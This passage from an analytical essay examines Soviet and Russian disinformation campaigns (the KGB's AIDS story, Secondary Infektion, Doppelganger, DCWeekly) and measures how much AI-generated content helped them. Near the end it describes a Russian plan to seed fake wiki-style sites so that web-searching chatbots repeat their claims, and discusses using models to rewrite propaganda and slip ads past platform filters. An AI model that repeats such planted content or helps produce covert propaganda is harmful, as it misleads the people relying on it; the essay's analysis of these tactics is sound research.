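There is more serious disagreement about how much the Stasi contributed. Erhard Geissler, a molecular biologist, spent more than five years in the Stasi's archives, and he and Robert Sprinkle concluded that the Stasi had achieved very little. The earliest Stasi document they found that mentions the story dates from 1986, when newspapers had been printing it for months. Segal seemed to them a stubborn man with a theory rather than an agent. He once told a journalist that even if seven Nobel prize winners disagreed with him, he was still right. The Stasi had trouble keeping track of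 him, and some senior officers worried that he would make East German science look ridiculous. In a 1992 book, Bohnsack and a colleague described the campaign as a joint KGB and Stasi production, but they apparently didn't know about the *Patriot* letter or the *Literaturnaya Gazeta* article.

Selvage and Nehring think the Stasi did more. On 6 September 1985, the day before the KGB's telegram, a Stasi officer opened a file called "Wind", which was meant to protect East German AIDS and genetics researchers from foreign spies. By the summer of 1986 the same officer had registered one or both of the Segals as "contact persons", a category for people who might not know they were dealing with the Stasi. That September, Wolfgang Mutz, deputy head of the Stasi's disinformation department, told the Bulgarians that his service had somehow drawn Segal to the subject. He also hinted that it had helped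 photocopy and distribute the Harare brochure.

Geissler and Sprinkle (2019), in *Were our critics right about the Stasi?*, replied that only three officers in one section had taken an interest in spreading the story, and that the officers' efforts were "late, limited, inept, and inconsequential". The paper also cited a German court case over a television documentary featuring the Segals. Selvage and Nehring had written that the Stasi helped to finance the film. The filmmakers deny this, and one of them sued for defamation. In 2017 an appeal court found Geissler and Sprinkle's earlier analysis persuasive.

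The best evidence that the Stasi directed Segal is Mutz's remark, and Mutz had a strong motive to impress an ally. The evidence that the Stasi helped spread the story is better, because the KGB told the Bulgarians in 1987 that it had been working on AIDS with its German colleagues since 1985. The Stasi probably gave Segal some help, but he probably would have promoted his theory anyway. The question may never be settled, because about 90% of the files of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch disappeared in 1989 and 1990, including the one on Denver.

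If Segal did act on his own, the campaign's most persuasive document cost the KGB and the Stasi nothing to write.

### Rumours that began in America

Others blamed the American government for AIDS before the KGB did. In openDemocracy's *Memetic engineering*, Selvage traces the idea to American gay newspapers no later than 1983. By 1985, after statistics had shown that the disease disproportionately affected Black Americans and Haitian immigrants, similar theories were appearing in Black newspapers.

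Both groups had reasons to suspect their government. Gay Americans had lived with decades of discrimination, and the Reagan administration was slow to respond as more of them died of AIDS. Black Americans could point to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black sharecroppers with syphilis from 1932 to 1972. For the sake of research, it never gave them effective treatment, even after penicillin was known to work. Creating a disease would be much worse than leaving one untreated, but the accusation did not sound absurd to people with this history.

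West Germans and Britons were also speculating. In January 1985 Erika Hickel, a Green member of the West German parliament, told the chamber that a laboratory might have created the AIDS virus by accident. Robert Strecker, an American doctor, argued that the virus combined visna with a cattle virus. His brother believed that communists had infiltrated American laboratories, whereas the KGB wanted people to blame the United States.

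According to Selvage, the KGB mainly added a location to the existing rumour. Its officers claimed that the virus had been made at Fort Detrick and spread the story abroad. Soviet and Western versions then reinforced each other. John Seale, a British specialist in venereal disease, at first believed that the virus had come from monkeys. He later wrote that the articles in *Literaturnaya Gazeta* had led him to consider seriously that it was man-made. On 26 December 1985, Moscow Radio cited him as a Western expert who had reached this conclusion.

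Seale is one of the few named people who said that a Soviet article had changed their minds. However, he thought the virus might just as well have come from a laboratory in Moscow, which was not the conclusion the KGB wanted.

### How many people believed it

Most surveys on this question asked Black Americans, many of whom suspected the virus was man-made. In 1990 the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a civil rights organisation, surveyed 1,056 Black church members in five cities. Thirty-five percent believed AIDS was a form of genocide, and about a third thought the virus was man-made. In a poll by *The New York Times* and the television station WCBS the same year, 10% of Black New Yorkers said the virus had been deliberately created in a laboratory to infect Black people, and another 19% thought this might be true.

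Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn published a more detailed survey in 2005, based on telephone interviews with 500 Black Americans aged 15 to 44. The share who agreed varied widely from one accusation to another.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| HIV is a man-made virus | 48% |
| AIDS was produced in a government laboratory | 27% |
| AIDS is a form of genocide against Black people | 15% |
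| The CIA created and spread HIV | 12% |

Writers most often quote the 48% figure, but the 27% figure is a better match for the KGB's story, which was about a government laboratory. Even the 27% figure is too broad, because the question did not mention Fort Detrick or the army.

These beliefs may have damaged people's health. In the 2005 survey, men who believed more strongly in conspiracies about AIDS used condoms less consistently. Nicoli Nattrass, a South African researcher whom Selvage and Nehring quote, writes that in the United States and South Africa such beliefs are associated with risky sex, not getting tested for HIV and not keeping to treatment. According to Selvage, believers probably reasoned that if doctors lie about where the virus came from, their advice about it may also be a lie. But some people might have believed the rumour and ignored the advice because they already distrusted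 doctors, in which case removing the rumour would not have changed their behaviour much.

South Africa is the most serious case. Thabo Mbeki, president from 1999 to 2008, and his health minister rejected mainstream science on AIDS and delayed access to effective drugs. By one estimate, the delay contributed to as many as 300,000 additional deaths. Selvage reports that both had come to believe theories from the internet, including the one about Fort Detrick. Blaming the KGB for all these deaths would be a mistake. Mbeki is best known for questioning whether HIV causes AIDS, and that doubt is a more direct reason to withhold antiviral drugs than a belief that Americans made the virus.

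### Why surveys cannot measure the KGB's share

In the 2005 survey, 27% of Black Americans blamed a government laboratory for AIDS, but nobody knows how many would have done so without the KGB's campaign. If 26% would have, the campaign added one percentage point; if 10% would have, it added 17. The survey is equally consistent with both, because it counted everyone who believed the story, wherever they heard it. Some people would certainly have believed it anyway, since the rumour was in American newspapers before the campaign began in earnest.

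In the 1990 New York poll, a quarter of Black respondents said it was true that the government deliberately made drugs easy to get in poor Black neighbourhoods to harm Black people. That was more than twice the share who said it was true that the AIDS virus was made in a laboratory, although no known Soviet campaign had promoted the drug accusation. The two accusations differ in many ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that distrust could produce such beliefs without a Soviet campaign.

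Selvage and Nehring suggest using the words "Fort Detrick" as a tracer, since the KGB popularised that detail. If someone says that the virus came from Fort Detrick, the story probably passed through the KGB's version at some point. Researchers later used the word "Cartier" in a similar way to follow an invented story about Ukraine's president. "Fort Detrick" is a less precise tracer, though. The site had been the centre of the American biological weapons programme, so anyone inventing a story about germ warfare might have chosen it. Followers of the American conspiracy theorist Lyndon LaRouche also said AIDS was created there, but blamed Soviet infiltrators. And a person who heard the KGB's version could easily have forgotten the laboratory's name and remembered only that the story blamed the government.

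With a large enough collection of newspapers, a researcher could count how often Black and gay papers mentioned Fort Detrick before and after October 1985, and record which sources they cited. In October 1987, for example, *Gay Community News* published *AIDS and genes* (Shively, 1987), a long article that drew on Segal and mentioned graffiti in Washington reading "AIDS/Gay Genocide". Such counts would show how much of the American conversation came from Soviet-promoted texts, but not how many readers changed their minds.

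The best evidence of how the coverage affected belief would be surveys taken before and after the story arrived, in towns whose newspapers printed it and similar towns whose newspapers did not. If belief rose by 8 points in the first group and 5 in the second, the coverage would have added about 3 points, as long as the towns did not differ in other ways. American surveys do not cover readers in Africa, which would be the more important place to look because the KGB and Segal aimed much of their effort there and people had fewer competing accounts of where AIDS came from.

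### How the campaign receded

The Active Measures Working Group began in 1981 and had helped expose the forged Klan leaflets in 1984. The State Department chaired it, and its members came from the CIA, the Pentagon, the Justice Department and the US Information Agency (USIA), which handled American public relations abroad. Embassies reported each appearance of a false story, and the group analysed the reports and published its findings. According to a summary published by the LSE, the group made a point of backing every public complaint with evidence.

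The group's 1987 State Department report, *Soviet Influence Activities*, gave a chapter to AIDS. It recorded at least 32 uses of the story in Soviet media between January and June 1987, explained why Segal's biology was wrong, and quoted Soviet scientists who disagreed with him. Those scientists were very useful to the group because readers who distrusted American officials about American weapons might still believe a Soviet virologist.

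Exposure alone had not stopped the campaign by the summer of 1987. On 15 July, USIA director Charles Wick complained to the president's national security adviser that Soviet disinformation had not decreased despite American protests. He proposed holding back some scientific and biomedical exchanges until it did (Wick, 1987, *Shultz-Shevardnadze Talks/Soviet Disinformation*). That summer a senior USIA official told the Soviets that cooperation on AIDS research might end, and they promised to stop, according to Hi-storylessons, an educational site on European history. AIDS was spreading in the Soviet Union by then, so Soviet doctors needed both foreign research and a public that understood the disease.

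On 23 October 1987, Secretary of State George Shultz met Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow and challenged him about the AIDS story. Atlas's *Gorbachev angered by U.S. report on disinformation* describes Gorbachev angrily pulling a copy of the State Department's report from his papers. Shultz said afterwards that the copy was "all marked up". On 30 October, the government newspaper *Izvestiya* published an article by two Soviet scientists who denied that AIDS was man-made.

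The timing makes it likely that American pressure hastened the retreat. Schoen and Lamb (2012), in *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications*, credit the group with making the Soviet Union "pay a price for disinformation" that its leaders felt. But the pressure worked because Gorbachev wanted better relations with Washington. The same report would probably have had less effect on a government that expected nothing from the United States.

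The story continued to circulate. When Gorbachev visited Washington in December 1987, American officials showed him that it was still in use. The documentary with the Segals aired in West Germany in 1989 and in Britain in 1990. Russia's foreign intelligence service admitted the KGB's role in 1992, but people later spread the claim about Fort Detrick on the internet without the KGB's help.

### Whether cheaper fabrication would have helped

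In 1983 the KGB told a story about Fort Detrick and hardly anyone noticed. From 1985 it told much the same story, and newspapers in 80 countries picked it up. Fabrication had not become noticeably cheaper in those two years, but more people had heard of AIDS and were afraid of it, Soviet national media had taken up the story, a professor had endorsed it, and a British tabloid had printed it. These changes came at about the same time, so we cannot tell how much each one contributed.

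A language model would have improved the letter's English. The letter, supposedly by a well-known American scientist, contained mistakes such as "one more type of biological weapons" and "unsuspected patients" for unsuspecting ones. With perfect English, it would still have appeared in the same small newspaper. A model could also have produced a thousand variations, but the KGB did not need them once wire services and foreign editors were translating and reprinting the story at their own expense. The Streckers, LaRouche and others were also already supplying plenty of theories about AIDS for free, some of which blamed communists or the Soviets.

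Segal's study is the step where easier fabrication might have mattered. In 1986 many African readers wanted an explanation of AIDS that did not blame Africa, and few documents offered one in scientific language. The KGB and the Stasi were lucky that Segal, a retired biologist in East Berlin, wanted to write such a study. Today, an intelligence service without such a scientist could have a language model write a paper with references, diagrams and plausible errors in an afternoon, and revise it whenever a virologist found a mistake.

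It would still need a real author. The *Sunday Express* could interview Segal, and journalists who looked him up would have found a former university professor with decades of work behind him. An invented scientist could have made the same arguments but would have been much easier to expose. The *Patriot* letter, attributed to an anonymous scientist, went almost unread until the Soviet press revived it.

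## Secondary Infektion and Doppelganger: mass forgery online

Jakob Segal, a real professor, argued for the KGB's AIDS story. The operators of a later Russian forgery campaign instead invented a new author for almost every story, and hardly any of the stories found an audience. Investigators who described the campaign in 2019 called it Secondary Infektion, after the popular name for the AIDS operation.

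Another Russian campaign, Doppelganger, began in 2022 and published its stories on copies of well-known news sites. Both campaigns had plenty of false material but had trouble getting people to look at it, so they are good cases for asking how much making forgeries more cheaply would have helped.

### A new account for every forgery

In *Exposing Secondary Infektion*, a Graphika report, Nimmo, Francois and colleagues (2020) found at least 2,500 items that the earlier campaign's operators had posted in seven languages on more than 300 platforms between January 2014 and early 2020. The items included about 250 images, nearly all of them suspected forgeries. That is about 42 a year, compared with the four or five major Soviet forgeries of American documents that the CIA had counted.

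The operators typically forged a letter, wrote an article about the supposed leak, and posted it on a forum from a new account. They then abandoned the account and opened others to post translations. On a German site about China, one account lasted seven minutes and made a single post. This method made the operators hard to trace, and Nimmo and colleagues could not identify which Russian organisation employed them. But every new account started without followers or a reputation. Many Reddit communities automatically rejected the posts because the accounts were less than a day old, yet the operators kept using new accounts.

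The forgeries were often careless. A forged letter from the Spanish foreign minister misspelled his name in the signature. A fake blog post attributed to the Swedish politician Carl Bildt discussed interference in Sweden's election under the headline of his real post about Syria. Some readers mocked the stories as the work of Russian trolls. A language model could have corrected the grammar and perhaps prevented some of the mockery, but that would not have helped a post get past a filter that checked only the age of the account.

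The operators had earlier tried creating long-lasting characters. The most successful was a Russian-language blogger whose profile picture was a blue-tinted photo of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. He wrote at least 226 posts, mostly sarcastic attacks on Ukraine, and readers replied to some of them. A Russian news site once cited another character as an "American blogger". The operators dropped most of these characters in mid-2016, possibly because long-lived accounts are easier to catch. AI would make it much cheaper to run hundreds of such characters, but cost was not the obstacle if the operators dropped them to avoid detection.

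One of the few forgeries to spread was a 2015 letter in which Ukraine's parliamentary speaker supposedly asked the United States to get President Petro Poroshenko nominated for the Nobel Peace Prize. The British conspiracy theorist David Icke shared the story, a writer for a Canadian conspiracy website treated the letter as real, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik then picked it up. The story spread among people who already distrusted Western governments, as the demand argument predicts.

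Nimmo and colleagues concluded that Secondary Infektion had achieved less for its effort than any other operation Graphika had studied. They judged impact by how much a story was shared and featured in public debate, which would miss an official who believed a forged letter without saying so. They also could not count posts that platforms had already deleted. Still, the operators could see that almost nobody was responding, yet they continued for six years. Nimmo and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the operators had to meet production quotas.

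### The genuine British trade papers

The campaign's one big success involved documents that were apparently genuine. In October 2019 an account linked to the campaign posted on Reddit unredacted papers from trade talks between Britain and the United States. The accompanying text was as clumsy as usual ("Great Britain is standing on her knees"). Other new accounts posted German versions, and a Twitter account repeatedly tagged British politicians and journalists.

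The papers attracted little attention until someone emailed them to British activists and the Labour Party. Labour's leader, Jeremy Corbyn, then presented them publicly shortly before the December general election, and the national media covered them widely. Nimmo first noted how closely the posts resembled Secondary Infektion in *UK Trade Leaks* (2019). Reddit then banned 61 accounts that it believed belonged to a Russian campaign, twelve of which had helped spread the papers (Nimmo, 2019, *UK Trade Leaks and Secondary Infektion*).

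This is unusually good evidence about the effect of placement, because the documents were the same before and after the emails. They went almost unnoticed on Reddit but became national news once a major party's leader presented them. An election campaign had also begun by then, and nobody outside the operation knows exactly how the papers got from Reddit to Labour. Still, getting them to Corbyn did more to spread them than a better Reddit post would have.

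The papers' authenticity probably mattered too. Labour could present them without much risk that the government would prove them fake, and journalists could question ministers about their contents. The Zinoviev letter shows that a forgery can be treated the same way if officials vouch for it, but none of Secondary Infektion's 250 or so suspected forgeries had that support. Using AI to imitate a government document cheaply would not make the government confirm that it is real.

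Even in this case, the only demonstrated success was in getting coverage. Labour lost the election heavily, and no study has isolated the papers' effect on votes.

### Cloned newspapers without the newspapers' readers

Doppelganger's operators copied the appearance of real news sites, including *Der Spiegel* and *Bild* in Germany and *The Washington Post* in the United States. They hosted the copies at addresses that differed slightly from the real ones. The articles on the copies were false or slanted, but links to other stories led to the genuine site. The operators drew readers by posting comments with links on social media and buying advertisements.

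The Social Design Agency, a Moscow company founded in 2001, ran the campaign with another contractor, Struktura, for Russia's presidential administration. In 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the agency's files to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the Estonian news outlet Delfi. Rid analysed them in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024). Pamment and Tsurtsumia examined them at greater length for Lund University in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025).

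The campaign drew a small audience for its size. The agency had just over 100 staff, and the campaign used about 700 fake sites. The sites had about 800,000 views between November 2023 and August 2024, an average of about four per site per day. The operators also posted 24,375 links to fake *Bild* articles, most of which received little or no engagement.

The agency's own claims about its output are larger. One internal document credits it with 39,899 pieces of content from January to April 2024, including about 1,500 articles and more than 4,600 videos and video memes. According to another, cited in a Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) investigation reposted by FinChannel, its bots posted nearly 34 million comments aimed at Ukrainian institutions and media in the same four months. That would be more than 40 comments for every view the fake news sites received in ten months. The ratio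 cannot measure success because the comments and the sites had different audiences, but it shows that the agency could already produce some kinds of content in practically unlimited quantities.

Rid sees less ambition here than in the Cold War. In a podcast interview, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), he points out that the KGB tried to fool journalists because they could pass a story on to a vast audience. The Social Design Agency copied journalists' names and their newspapers' designs. A copy of *Bild* costs little to make, but it doesn't come with the newspaper's readers, so the agency had to find its own.

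Rid found only one mention of AI in the leaked files, a June 2023 instruction for staff to use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make memes in the style of Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky. He took timing errors in the agency's logs as a sign that people were doing most of the posting by hand.

The files are incomplete, though. Doppelganger's operators used ChatGPT until OpenAI closed their accounts in 2024. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, also found AI-generated voiceovers in another of the agency's campaigns, Operation Undercut, from December 2023. The 800,000 views therefore come from a period when the operators already had access to AI, although they may not have used it much.

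### How much the agency could have saved on content

The agency's payroll offers a way to apply the budget ceiling from the first section, which limits the growth in output to 1/(1−s) when fabrication takes a share s of the budget. About 22 of its roughly 100 staff were writers, translators, cartoonists and video makers. If AI had done all their work for nothing, the ceiling would have been

1/(1 − 0.22) = 1.28.

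The agency could have produced 28% more items with the same money. If the extra items had drawn as many readers on average as the others, the sites' views would have risen from 800,000 to about 1.03 million.

This calculation assumes that everyone was paid the same and that payroll was the whole budget. It also assumes that the agency would have spread the savings across its other work in the old proportions, and that nobody would have needed to check what the AI wrote. If skilled writers earned more than the people who posted links, the share spent on content would be higher than 22%. Including the cost of advertising, servers and web addresses would lower it.

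The largest uncertainty is how many remote workers made content, since the calculation assumes none did. At least some hired writers probably worked outside the core team. Explainer's *The Return of the “Doppelganger”* describes one, called Sasha, who wrote articles on assigned topics and learned who he was working for only when he recognised those topics in the leaked documents. If all the remote workers made content, the share would be nearly half and the ceiling nearly two.

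| Assumption | Share spent on content | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 22 made content, and a fifth of the budget went on advertising and technology | 18% | 1.21 times |
| Only the 22 made content, and staff were the whole budget | 22% | 1.28 times |
| All the remote workers made content too | Nearly 50% | Nearly 2 times |

The lower figures seem more realistic, because the agency had many other jobs to fill. Rid estimates that 20 to 25 people monitored foreign media, Telegram groups and debates on social media, about as many as made the content. AI could also have reduced the cost of this monitoring, because it can summarise newspapers. The agency needed the monitoring partly to decide what to forge, but making it cheaper is different from making forgery cheaper.

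### Advertisements that bought an audience

The counts of site views and ignored links leave out much of what people saw, because the agency also bought advertisements on Facebook. Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025), in *Influence by Design*, analysed 480 leaked screenshots from Facebook's tool for managing advertising campaigns. Between May and July 2022, the agency's advertisements appeared at least 15.2 million times and brought its websites at least 74,000 clicks, for about $48,000, or about 65 cents a click.

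The agency kept advertising after the European Union sanctioned it in July 2023. Bouchaud and colleagues estimate that it spent about $331,000 on advertisements in the EU between August 2023 and October 2024. They estimate that these advertisements drew 123,000 clicks in their summary, but 192,000 in their main text. They had no click data for this period, so they assumed that people clicked as often as in 2022.

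Clicks also understate how many people got the message, because many advertisements contained a cartoon that readers could understand without visiting a website. Two days after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, advertisements in France and Germany accused Ukraine of selling weapons to terrorists. They reached more than 237,000 accounts in two or three days. This is strong evidence that people saw Doppelganger's material, although seeing an accusation while scrolling is very different from believing it.

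An operator with a cheap and dependable way to buy attention also gains more from free content than the ceiling of 1.28 suggests. If each of the 22 content makers earned a hypothetical $1,000 a month, replacing them would save $22,000 a month, almost as much as the roughly $23,000 a month that the agency was spending on EU advertisements. The agency could nearly double its EU advertising by spending all the savings on it, even though its total output would not double.

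But the agency's access to advertising was unreliable. Staff complained in June 2024 that political advertising on Facebook had become impossible in Germany, though they still saw "loopholes" in France, Italy and Poland. They discussed how much political content an advertisement could safely include and noted that cat videos were doing well. More money would not have solved this problem. AI might have helped the agency get advertisements past Facebook's filters by producing many variations to test, but this would not have made the message more convincing.

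The agency's artists already worked quickly, which limited the time AI could have saved. Bouchaud and colleagues matched 76 of the agency's cartoons to 360 advertisements. The agency used 68% of these cartoons within a week of drawing them, and at least three on the same day.

### The meme that Elon Musk shared

In its records, the agency also takes credit for a meme mocking Zelenskyy that Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared. Users reshared it 86,000 times, according to FinChannel. If the agency's claim is true, this one meme may have reached more people than all 700 fake sites did in ten months.

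But the agency had good reason to claim popular material as its own. Rid found its internal claims too poorly documented to accept as proof. Its staff usually amplified arguments Americans were already having, so it is hard to know where a particular joke began.

Even if the agency made the meme, its audience came from Musk. Cheaper production could still help by giving famous people more memes to choose from. Suppose, as in the earlier model of TikTok videos, that each item has a small, independent chance of becoming a hit, and that the chance of a hit this large is one in 40,000, about the number of items the agency said it made in four months. The agency would then have a 63% chance of at least one such hit in that time. Raising output by 28% would increase the chance to 72%, and doubling output would increase it to 86%. That is a real gain, but memes were already among the cheapest things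 the agency made, so it hardly needed AI to make more of them.

### Why the agency celebrated being caught

Researchers and journalists exposed Doppelganger within months of its launch, and the agency collected the coverage. One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about its work, and in September 2023 the monitoring team was gathering foreign articles about Doppelganger for a report on the agency's achievements. The first sentence of a promotional video made for the presidential administration used the name "Doppelganger", which outsiders had given the campaign.

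This makes sense for a contractor that had to persuade officials in Moscow to keep paying it. The agency's engagement figures were weak, and it could not easily show that it had changed any German's mind about Ukraine. An article in a major Western newspaper describing a dangerous Russian operation was easy to translate and looked like independent confirmation. KGB officers had counted planted articles for much the same reason, but they had to get their own message printed, while the Social Design Agency could count articles that told readers its message was false.

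Fact-checks served the same purpose. For one internal report, staff calculated what share of nine months of posts by fact-checking organisations in France, Germany, Italy and Spain concerned the agency's material. They concluded that the campaign was succeeding in France and Germany and recommended expanding it in the other two countries. This was a poor measure of influence because fact-checkers choose what to investigate, and a famous Russian campaign is an obvious choice. A high share may show only that they were looking for it.

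Pamment and Tsurtsumia conclude that some Western analyses overestimated Doppelganger's impact and that the agency used countermeasures to strengthen its position. Rid partly agrees, but he considers the publicity a real effect because about a hundred people made much of the West worry about them. He may be right that this is worth something to Moscow, but nobody has measured whether the coverage made readers more afraid of Russia or less trusting of genuine news. Coverage that exposes a fake *Bild* article also warns readers about it.

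If officials reward activity and press coverage, a contractor benefits from AI even when the extra content persuades nobody. Researchers have more fake sites to find, and the contractor can report their findings to officials. The spread of AI among propagandists is therefore weak evidence that it makes their campaigns more effective, because it may only help them meet targets for activity and coverage.

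Articles about the agency's power helped it win funding, but the 2024 leak of its internal files made its client suspicious. According to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, a presidential administration official, Sofia Zakharova, drew up questions after the leak for the agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, including why he had taken notes on closed meetings and whether he worked for foreign intelligence. Losing web addresses and accounts also hurt the agency, because it had to replace them. EU DisinfoLab (2024), a Brussels research group, judged that opponents had damaged the campaign but not ended it, and DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes its network as still operating.

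### The 2026 leaks

Another leak, in May 2026, contained several dozen documents and screenshots from a chat system used by the agency's staff and Russian officials. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes plans to stage vandalism and blame it on others. In September 2025, for example, a group left severed pigs' heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and Islamic centres in and around Paris. The internal report on the operation included a boast of "wide coverage in world media outlets" and ended with a long list of news articles. After another group blocked the exhaust pipes of hundreds of German cars to discredit the Greens, a participant in the chats proudly shared an article by the broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

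These operations got real journalists to report an event, as the KGB had tried to do with forged documents. The pigs' heads were outside the mosques, and the deception was only about who had put them there and why. AI could do little to make this cheaper, since most of the work was finding people to travel to Paris and take the risk. A Serbian court later convicted three of the people involved.

The leaked reports also claim more than ten million views for an invented story that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, owned a villa in Marseille, and more than 86 million for another that Zelenskyy had bought his mother a flat in Dubai. These numbers are far higher than those for the cloned news sites, but they come from the operators and count views on social media, where a view may last only a second.

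Sources also disagree about which operation was responsible. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* links the Dubai story to the Social Design Agency, while gnidaproject attributes both stories to Storm-1516, the campaign behind the Cartier story, and believes that Storm-1516's team wrote the reports. Laine and colleagues caution that many of the files do not name an author. The second attribution fits the reports better, because they credit 17 to 19 "counterparties" with spreading the stories, a method Storm-1516 is known for, and say that these outlets or people alone brought in millions of views. If gnidaproject is right, the operation with better distributors reached a much larger audience than the one that had set up hundreds of fake news sites.

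The agency's plans for 2026 rely more on AI. They include hundreds of videos for French social media and a "self-filling knowledge base", aimed at Germany, that already held more than 200,000 pages. The planners also wanted a database to track nearly 10,000 influential people's accounts, presumably because they still needed to know whom to copy, court or provoke. The agency also still used human workers. The 49 people working for it whom Britain sanctioned in May 2026 included writers, translators and video makers.

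The knowledge base may be the plan that benefits most from cheap text. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports that the agency wanted a network of Wikipedia-style sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to influence what both people and chatbots say about politics. No person would read 200,000 pages, and paying people to write them would be far too expensive. But a chatbot that searches the web needs to find only one of those pages to repeat its claims to someone who has never heard of the agency. That would give the agency the placement it failed to get from its cloned newspapers, unless the companies running chatbots learn to exclude its sites.

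## DCWeekly: a Russian propaganda site that switched to AI

DCWeekly, a Russian-run website that posed as an American news outlet, came close to the ideal test described earlier, in which an operation changes only how it writes. Its operators began using AI on 20 September 2023, and researchers have a nearly complete record of the site's posts from before and after that date.

The BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed DCWeekly in December 2023. Its operators used a standard news template, invented the journalists, and published more than a dozen fictional stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one about Zelenskyy buying luxury yachts. The site's thousands of other articles were probably meant to convince anyone who followed a link to the yacht story that they had reached a real newspaper.

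### Before and after the switch

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, analysed the 22,889 articles that DCWeekly posted from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied every article from a small group of other websites, mainly the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and changed little except the name of the source. After that date, the articles shared their facts, quotations and pictures with stories from Fox News and Russian state media, but the wording was new. One article from the first day of the new wording disclosed that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other articles included stray notes from the model that revealed the operators' instructions, such as being cynical about NATO or favouring Republicans. The operators also had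 the model score source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. Output had fallen in the two months just before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

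DCWeekly's main gain from AI was probably a wider choice of source articles, since the site had hardly any writers to replace and copying an article costs no more than having a model rewrite it. Before the switch, the operators needed English articles that already had the right slant. Afterwards, they could take an ordinary Fox News report or a Russian article and have the model add the slant or translate it. The rewritten articles were also harder to expose, because searching for a sentence no longer led to the original.

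Wack and colleagues also found that the range of topics grew. They used a statistical model that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics, and measured the mixture by its entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈),

where p₁ is the share of the article about the first topic, and so on. Entropy is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as the mixture becomes more even. With natural logarithms, an article split 92 to 8 between two topics scores 0.28, and one split 83 to 17 scores 0.46. The average at DCWeekly rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

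The wider choice of sources is better evidence that the site's range grew than the rise in entropy is. The researchers calculated entropy for each article and averaged the results, so the rise means that a typical article mixed more topics. A site that covered 28 subjects would score zero if each article covered only one.

The site's subjects also changed, according to a classifier that scored articles from 0 to 1 on each subject. The average score for guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for domestic American news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October could explain some of this, but the scores for guns and crime still rose after the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

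### Whether the AI articles persuaded people

To find out whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles related to the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. They showed them to 880 American adults, with one group reading earlier articles and the other reading later ones. Participants then rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site.

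Both sets of articles raised agreement substantially. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results make a large loss of persuasiveness unlikely, but the survey could have missed a small one.

This evidence covers only production and how articles appealed to survey participants who had agreed to read them. Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people visited DCWeekly, or whether the invented stories about Ukraine spread further after the switch. In the rough formula from the first section, the number of items rose to 2.4 times its earlier level and the effect per reader stayed about the same, but nobody knows how exposure changed. The total effect would have risen only if the average article drew more than 42% (1/2.4) as many readers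 as before the switch.

The background articles may have served their purpose without being read, though. Someone who followed a link to the yacht story might glance at the front page to see whether the site looked real, and more than doubling the number of articles behind that page would hardly change that person's impression.

Over the eight months, DCWeekly averaged about 94 articles a day, or 660 a week. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that the Internet Research Agency's 400 staff published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak in the 2016 campaign. A website could therefore approach the Agency's volume by copying and rewriting. But the Agency's posts reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, which required working accounts, pages and groups as well as content.

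Cheap production may have helped the operators most after the BBC exposed them. Within months, several near-identical sites appeared that also used AI and posed as newspapers from other American cities. If a template and a language model can fill a new site quickly, the operators lose less when they abandon the old one. They still have to attract visitors to the replacement, which Doppelganger's copied newspapers struggled to do.

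The survey repeated the method of an earlier experiment on GPT-3, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with six articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian state backing. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences with the article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three new articles. In December 2021, 8,221 Americans read some of these articles or the originals and said whether they agreed with certain claims, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall.

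| What participants had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles written from an improved prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from an improved prompt | 52.7% |

The 21.2-percentage-point effect of AI propaganda given in the first section is the difference between 45.6% and 24.4%, so it already includes some human selection. The 52.7% for the best articles is probably higher than a propagandist could achieve, because a propagandist would have to choose articles before publication. The researchers chose them by how many participants agreed after reading them, so some may have ranked highest only because of who happened to read them.

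GPT-3 is now a very old model, and current ones write far better. But the human-written propaganda was not a demanding standard, since only 52.4% of participants thought it was well written.

### What a model saves on each post

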